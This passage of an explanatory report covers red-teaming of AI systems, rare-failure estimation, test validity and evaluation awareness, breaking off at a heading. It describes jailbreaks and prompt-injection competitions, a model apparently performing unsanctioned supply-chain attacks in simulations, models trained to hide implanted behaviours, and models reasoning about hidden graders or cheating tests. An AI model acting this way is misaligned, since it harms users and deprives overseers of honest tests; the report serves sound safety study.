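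*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of a rare failure from the model's answers alone. RareTrap starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produced the worst answers, generates new prompts near those, and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage and the fraction of the last batch that causes the failure. If a tester keeps the worst tenth three times, and 30 of 100 prompts in the last batch cause the failure, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

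Eshra and colleagues applied this to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They looked for answers that run on far too long, which are expensive but not dangerous. In the ten open models, they also looked for answers that repeat themselves. They generated the prompts with a mathematical rule that strings together fragments of words, so every model was tested on the same well-defined population of prompts. A different rule gives quite different probabilities, so they present the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as the rates that users would experience.

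Different methods give different estimates, and choosing between them requires a way of marking their errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that common error measures break down when a method returns zero, which often happens with very rare events. A logarithmic measure, for instance, gives an infinite penalty. If the true rate is *q* and the estimate is *p*, they propose a penalty of

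∫<sub>*q*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)<sup>−α</sup> d*t*.

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. The penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about the same as for a tenfold overestimate at α = 1.5, and nearly five times as large at α = 2.

Which method did best depended on α. The paper's own method, which also proceeds in stages but works on the model's internal activity, had the smaller bias and generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted more. A hospital might reasonably prefer the older method, while a company that has to investigate every alarm might not.

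Parulekar and Liu could make this comparison because earlier researchers had established the true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running the models on more than four billion random inputs for each type of text. That much testing is practical for the tiny networks of one, two and four layers that they studied, but hardly for a commercial model, so a vendor must pick an estimator without being able to check its accuracy at such low rates.

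## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Estimates of rare failures usually assume that inputs arrive more or less by chance, but some people choose inputs to cause a failure. For example, an applicant might add white text to a CV to fool a screening tool. If the trick works, a failure that would otherwise occur once in a million applications occurs every time that person applies. If the applicant then posts the trick on a forum, the tool's failure rate can jump overnight even though the tool hasn't changed. Red teams try to find such inputs before other people do.

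### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a board game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, which the intelligence agencies had failed to foresee, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

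Military red teams had mostly attacked plans before anyone carried them out. Computer security teams took the name but attacked systems that already existed. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began sending independent teams to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. AI companies later adopted the security teams' approach. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red team" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, a hackers' conference held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

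Majumdar and colleagues think the field has lost an older practice of questioning whether a product should be built. Under that practice, someone would have asked the hiring vendor, before it wrote any code, whether the delivery company needed a ranking at all and who would be harmed if the ranking was wrong. A team that arrives when the product is finished can show that the date-of-birth filter leaks, but by then it is hard to persuade anyone that the idea was bad. They propose red-teaming at seven stages of a product's life, from inception to retirement. That would be a lot of work for a small vendor, and nearly all the published numbers come from attacks on finished models.

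### One exercise, from scope to retest

Suppose the delivery company wants the hiring tool to send rejection emails without a recruiter's approval, and asks for a red-team exercise before allowing it. The company, the vendor and the team first agree that the team will attack a copy of the whole package, with the same model, instructions, text extractor and filter that clients use, and that it will leave real applicants' data alone. If they had limited the exercise to the model, the team would never have uploaded the crooked scan that breaks the extractor. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-team exercises are limited to the model.

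The team then writes a threat model, which describes who might make the system fail, what they want, what they can see and how much effort they will put in. One entry is an applicant with a free evening who sees only an acceptance or a rejection. Another is a careers coach who sells a CV template to 5,000 people and can learn from their results. The threat model should also include the vendor's staff, since some of them can edit the system's instructions. AI specialists tend to overlook insiders.

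The threat model determines whom the team recruits. Imitating the careers coach requires someone who has read thousands of CVs, and imitating the insider requires a security engineer. Red teams drawn from a company's own staff often know little about law, history or language, and most testing is in English. The vendor therefore also hires an employment lawyer and a Polish speaker.

The search lasts two weeks. Team members follow whatever looks promising and log every attempt, including the failed ones, because a list of successes doesn't show how hard each was to find.

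The team has written its scoring rule in advance. An attack counts if it lifts an applicant whom recruiters graded "weak" into the top twenty in at least four runs out of five. Attacks on chatbots are harder to score because that requires judging text. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Anthropic models, five judge models re-examined every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This filters out errors made by a single judge, though five similar models may all make the same mistake.

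The vendor ranks the findings by likelihood and harm, assigns an engineer to each one it plans to fix, and records which ones it won't fix. Fixing the problem with the white letters requires a change to the extractor, not to the model. In the retest, the team repeats the old attacks and tries new ones on the same weak spots. The vendor also reruns its 2,000 graded applications to check that the fixes haven't hurt honest applicants.

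Retesting a system after a fix is the easiest step of red-teaming to miss. In spring 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, took six hours to develop an attack on the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the attack worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the exercise did not show how well the new safeguards worked.

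### People at keyboards

In an early large exercise, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers to talk to language models and try to get them to say something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated how well the attack had gone. The models came in three sizes and with four levels of protection. Among models trained on human ratings to be harmless, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size.

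About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks, so the results depend heavily on their habits. Reviewers who later read the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

In August 2023 the AI Village at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, opened red-teaming to anyone willing to queue. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to state a falsehood or reveal a hidden card number. They attacked eight models without knowing which company had made which. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, counted 2,244 participants in its 2024 report. If each took one turn, they spent nearly 1,900 hours in total, far more than a company would usually pay for. However, the 50-minute slots were too short for anyone to find an attack that takes an expert an afternoon.

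### Public competitions against agents

An agent is a system that acts through software tools, for example by reading email and making payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants tried to make agents running on 22 models break their policies, for instance by disclosing confidential data or taking unauthorised actions. Participants succeeded more often when they placed instructions in material the agent would read, as with the white letters in a CV, than when they typed them to the agent directly.

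The attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A vendor therefore can't assume that switching to another laboratory's model will remove a weakness.

A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), focused on indirect attacks, with 464 participants, 13 models and 37 target behaviours. AISI and several leading laboratories sponsored it. People in open contests tend to target well-known models or copy attacks that worked for someone else. The organisers therefore gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so that the first model on each person's list was effectively random. They also removed exact duplicates before counting, though an attack with one word changed would still have counted as new.

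### Models that search other models

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) that a language model could automate the search for a chatbot's failures. The model wrote half a million questions for the chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke more of these, its success rate rose above 40%, but most of its questions became variations on one theme. Training that rewards only successes favours the kinds of questions that have already worked, so it finds more failures while testing a narrower range of questions.

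Current tools hold whole conversations with the model being tested. Anthropic released one, called Petri, in October 2025 because there were far more behaviours that might need checking than researchers could test by hand. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation, and an auditor model plays the other parts in it, including the user and any software tools, over many turns. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts against a fixed set of criteria.

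In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions on every model under test, and three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations per model. The third version, released in May 2026, has an add-on that runs the tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results would not come from a company with its own models in the comparison.

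Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used Petri to test whether the model would attack anything outside its assigned task, a simulation of an ordinary cybersecurity evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its actions included creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other people's software might depend on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figure describes what the model attempts without them. A human team would have had to build the fake projects by hand, and would be unlikely to build enough to compare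 three models.

### Flaws that researchers planted

Normally nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the flaws themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The team implanted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that displayed it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

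The investigator, another model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when it was limited to chat.

Giving the investigator transcripts from the first version of Petri lowered its success rate to 30.9%. The transcripts helped with some flaws. The investigator recognised a model that gives in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it caught a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it asked the target only about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test suspicions from the summaries. Petri's standard seeds at the time dealt largely with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage,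 which had little to do with most of the planted flaws.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied prompts for the target, so the investigator did not have to think of them all. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

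The best current investigators would probably do better than these rates, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and Petri has had two major revisions. In an earlier experiment, three of four human teams found the one hidden objective. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that flaws implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. A competent automated search can therefore miss a large share of a model's flaws, and its success depends on how the flaws arose, which an auditor of a commercial model will rarely know.

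### Why a success gives no failure rate

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many other attacks fail. It does not show how often the system fails, and the counts from large red-teaming exercises are a poor guide to that rate.

| Exercise | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | about 500,000 questions | over 18,000 | 3.7% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | about 17,000 conversations | about 2,700 | 15% |
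| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | about 1,800,000 attempts | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The share of attempts that succeed depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were, how hard the organisers made the challenges, and what counts as an attempt, so the figures don't show that the chatbots of 2023 were four times as fragile as the agents of 2025. Participants in the 2026 competition submitted 67,634 of their attacks for judging, and dividing the successes by submissions instead of chats gives 12.8%. The organisers of the 2025 competition also measured the share of target behaviours that an attack could produce at all. It was between 20% and 60% with one query per behaviour, and close to 100% for most models with ten.

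None of these attempts came from ordinary use, so the shares don't measure how often an ordinary user will meet a failure. They also don't measure how many distinct vulnerabilities there are. AISI has credited the 2025 competition with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities, but that is the number of successful attempts, and hundreds of them may have exploited the same vulnerability.

Automated searches have the same problem. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour. If AISI had added an equal number of simulations that contained nothing to attack, its 29.2% would have fallen to 14.6% without any change in GPT-6 Astra.

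Testers have to freeze the attacks and run the same set on every model to get a rate that others can reproduce, which turns red-teaming into testing. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the 2026 competition, does this with attacks from 19 public contests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a single attempt at chemical misuse a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. This is a sound comparison of the two models on one set of attacks, but a stronger set would raise both figures.

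### Hours and dollars

Red-teamers can also record how much effort an attack took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works across a range of harmful requests. They tested two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier one took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

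AISI's comparison is the best public evidence that safeguards have improved, but it covers only two systems and one field, biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. AISI measured only whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Safeguards improved much more slowly outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. A model's general ability doesn't help much either. When AISI compared models, scores on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition.

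*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI's researchers split known attacks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and worked out what it would cost an attacker to find a combination that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across every field tested and $24 for cyber misuse alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The search found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its method would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

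### What an empty search proves

The $14,000 is a lower bound only for attackers who search as FAR.AI did. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 guided by an expert. If 1,000 random draws all fail, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of working attacks in that pool, but someone might still find working attacks outside the pool or by choosing cleverly within it. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI writes that its result is "not a certificate of safety", and it deliberately held some attacks back.

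AuditBench makes it possible to put rough numbers on the value of finding nothing. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden flaw, and *d* the probability that the search would find it. Assume, generously, that the search never raises a false alarm. After an empty search, the probability that the flaw is there is

π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + 1 − π).

Someone who starts out 50% sure that a model has such a flaw, searches by chat alone (*d* = 35.5%) and finds nothing should still be 39% sure. With the best tool the figure is 30%. On the hardest models it is 44%, a reduction that barely justifies the search. To lower the figure from 50% to 5%, a search would have to catch about 95% of such flaws.

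Repeating the same search helps less than running independent ones, because it tends to miss the same flaws each time. Five independent searches that each catch 35.5% of flaws would together catch 89%. The plain investigator found the animal-welfare model nearly every time but almost never found the one that flatters Anthropic's researchers, because nothing led it to present itself as one of them. It did better when it searched differently, using a tool that prompted the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The tool brought up that affiliation, and the investigator then succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on two versions of the model.

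A more capable red-teamer can also find flaws that an earlier one missed. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with good security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it in every attempt, and a client who relied on that search would have been told the network was secure. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, got in on every run they completed, using routes AISI had not intended. Those routes may have come from mistakes by the people who built the network, which are the kind of flaw red teams are hired to find.

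Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had a similar history in the other direction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the American government restricted access three days later because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, and lifted the restriction at the end of the month after the problem had been addressed. In late July, FAR.AI reported that it had searched for a universal jailbreak in the model and found none. The repair may well have been good, but someone who saw only the July result would not have guessed that a jailbreak had led the government to restrict the model in June.

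### Repairs that cover only the reported cases

A red team reports examples of failures, and the quickest fix is to block those particular examples. A vendor could block attacks that use white text, for instance, but leave the tool open to the same attacks in very pale grey. Incomplete fixes are harder to detect in language models. Developers often fix a model by training it on better answers to the prompts that caused the failures, and nobody can tell from the weights whether this removed the fault or only stopped it from appearing on those prompts.

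Training a model on red-team findings can hide a problem without removing it, as Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately demonstrated in AuditBench. After they implanted behaviours in the models, the models often admitted to them when asked. The researchers used an automated red team to collect the prompts that drew confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the result. The models then confessed much less often, even on prompts that were not in the training. Yet all 56 models still showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. If someone had reported the confessions as the fault, the training would have looked like an excellent repair. The repairs that Dubiński and colleagues tested also hid misalignment in much the same way.

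After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot patch the copies other people run. Those people can also cheaply remove the model's refusals or disable the filters around it.

### The charge that it is for show

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed published exercises and research, and found little agreement on what a red team should attack, who should be on it, how long it should search or what it should disclose. A company can therefore choose an exercise it expects its product to pass and truthfully announce that experts have red-teamed it, so readers can conclude almost nothing from the announcement.

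In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), a Data & Society policy brief, Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming suits faults that everyone agrees on beforehand, such as leaking a card number, much better than it suits broader social harms. For example, the hiring tool failed the four-fifths rule, but each of its rankings may have looked reasonable by itself. A red team that attacks one CV at a time could work for months without noticing the gap between men's and women's selection rates, which an auditor could calculate in a minute from three months of shortlists.

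Majumdar and colleagues accept much of this. They write that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a process for tracking and ranking the findings, fixing them, and checking that the fixes cause no new problems. They propose making it one part of a wider testing programme and copying computer security's reporting system, with standard forms for describing flaws and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. They admit that methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically, and they did not run an experiment comparing companies with and without their proposed framework.

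AISI's figures give some support to their view. When AISI attacked many systems, the safeguards on some took hours to break and those on others took minutes. It attributes the difference mostly to how much effort and money the developer had put into building, testing and deploying defences, and it explains the gap between biology and everything else the same way. So attacking a product does little for its safety unless somebody has the time and budget to act on the result. For the hiring vendor, that could mean keeping two engineers free for the month after the exercise and giving someone the authority to postpone the rejection emails.

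Reporting a weakness can help companies other than the one that commissioned the search. If the white letters succeed because of the laboratory's model, every other vendor that builds on it probably has the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues describe centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to news about that model, much as software companies already warn each other about security holes. Without such a system, the vendor's red team protects only that vendor, and an applicant can try the same trick on another job site.

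## Does a system behave in use as it did in the test?

After the repairs, the hiring tool passes its test again, and the delivery company wants to know whether its own recruiters can expect the same results. That depends on whether the test is valid, meaning that its results are good evidence of how the tool will behave in real use. A test can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. For example, counting the words in a CV gives the same total each time, but the total doesn't help a recruiter find a good driver.

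A test can lack validity for three main reasons. It may measure the wrong thing, such as agreement with recruiters who marked people down for career breaks. The test conditions may differ from those in use, for example if the vendor tested typed CVs but the depot receives photographs of handwritten forms. Or the system may react to being tested and behave differently when nobody is scoring it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the real world. It lists three causes: many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. It also concludes that testing before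 release has become harder since January 2025, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

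Bean's team searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. After keyword searches and screening by a language model, 29 experts reviewed the candidates and kept 445 benchmarks.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares the task with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
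| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts, such as "harmlessness", that experts define in several ways or don't define clearly. Two harmlessness benchmarks could therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake. The lack of statistical tests also makes league tables harder to interpret. If two models score 82% and 84% on 500 questions, the gap could easily be chance.

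Some benchmarks borrow their questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers, on which language models do worse. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can lose the mark for a correct answer because of a misplaced bracket.

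When two of Bean's reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out the private tests that AI companies run. But disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain why they found so few published benchmarks with realistic tasks.

A benchmark can miss a serious fault. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

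The software around the model also affects the score. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public part of a benchmark of small games in the official test software. It scored 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that compresses long histories. The higher figure is closer to what a customer would get from those products, but a vendor that builds its own software around the model can't assume it will get either score.

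### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

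In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, but missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had not given antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 cases, so about one alarm in 38 could have improved treatment.

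Much of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Wong's team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A later Michigan study used only data from before any treatment or medical test, and the model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

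Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

Part of the problem was a wrong measure, but the setting also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that almost all the variation between results came from real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from Epic's figures or Michigan's how the alarm would perform on its own wards.

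### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is a different type of model, trained locally and on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, where the old version had failed.

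| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC, counting each visit once | AUC, counting every score | Alarm level that catches 60% | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's alarm level of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, even though the product has the same name at both. The AUC also depends on whether the tester counts each visit once or counts every score. The first method suits a decision doctors make once per patient, such as putting someone on a watch list, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who gets alarms all night.

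The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was ready, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm level in the table catches about 42% of Michigan's cases.

The last column depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Suppose a fraction π of patients have it, and the alarm goes off for a fraction *s* of them and a fraction *f* of everyone else. The share of alarms that are right is then

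*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

At Michigan, π was 4.1%, *s* was 60% and *f* was 17%, so 13% of the model's alarms were right. On a sample in which half the patients had sepsis, 78% would have been right. Testers like balanced samples because fewer cases are needed, so the delivery company should ask what share of the vendor's 2,000 test applications came from strong applicants.

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the new version on its own patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

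### The missing user

Unlike Epic's alarm, which goes to trained staff, medical chatbots answer the public directly. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Tests of these chatbots often start from a doctor's clear write-up of a case and leave out the patient's own attempt to describe it.

A randomised Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean measured how much difference the user makes. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public used language models to work through medical scenarios, and the researchers also gave the scenarios to the models alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. Testing only the models would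 therefore have greatly overestimated how well people would do with them.

The models evidently had the medical knowledge, so the loss must have come from people's messages, the models' questions, or how people interpreted the replies. The participants worked from scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than they did.

Hua and colleagues studied the start of such conversations in a small demonstration with three models and four invented patients. One patient writes only that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The patient mentions only later that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, which can be an emergency. None of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were given a short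 instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12 conversations, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Each model was tested on each case only once with the instruction and once without it, so the results show that the problem occurs but are too few to give a reliable rate.

The demonstration also exposed a problem with scripted tests. The patient mentions the diabetes in a later message whatever the model does, so a model that never asks can still reach the right answer. Hua's team therefore repeated two of the cases with another model playing a patient who revealed facts only when asked.

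Simulated patients can also push back. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes more than 5,000 turns between simulated users and triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but their advice tended to become less urgent when the user played down the symptoms. In a Kenyan deployment, the advice stayed urgent in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After the developers changed the instructions and the software that routes messages around the model, it stayed urgent in all 9. Because the same scenarios were used to find the fault and check the repair, a test on new ones would be stronger evidence.

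An unrealistic test can also make a product look worse than it is. *CARE-Bench* cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures they record.

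### Detecting evaluation awareness

A language model may also detect that it is being tested from signs such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often mentions of a test appear in the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer.

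*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study followed o3, a 2025 model, through a stage of training that rewarded it for success at difficult tasks. Some of the tests examined the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In those tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during the training, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment.

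They also measured "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario, whether or not the model identifies the scenario as a test. One model given an impossible coding task wrote about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment.

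Some researchers look instead for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. They record it while the model reads test prompts and ordinary ones, then fit a simple rule, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.7 for the best probe in each of six models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that awareness grows with size along a regular curve across 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. But a probe might succeed only because test prompts are tidier than real ones, and even a good probe doesn't show that the difference in internal activity affects the model's behaviour.

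It is harder to say how common test awareness is in 2026 models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or recognised them without mentioning it, and OpenAI cautioned against assuming that the lower count was good news. OpenAI had already written in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people cannot read.

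Metagaming rarely appears in what models write in real use. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with the company's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, and the figures can't be compared directly with each other or with the test results. Still, the rates are so low that the tests probably cause much of the metagaming seen during testing.

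### How far behaviour shifts

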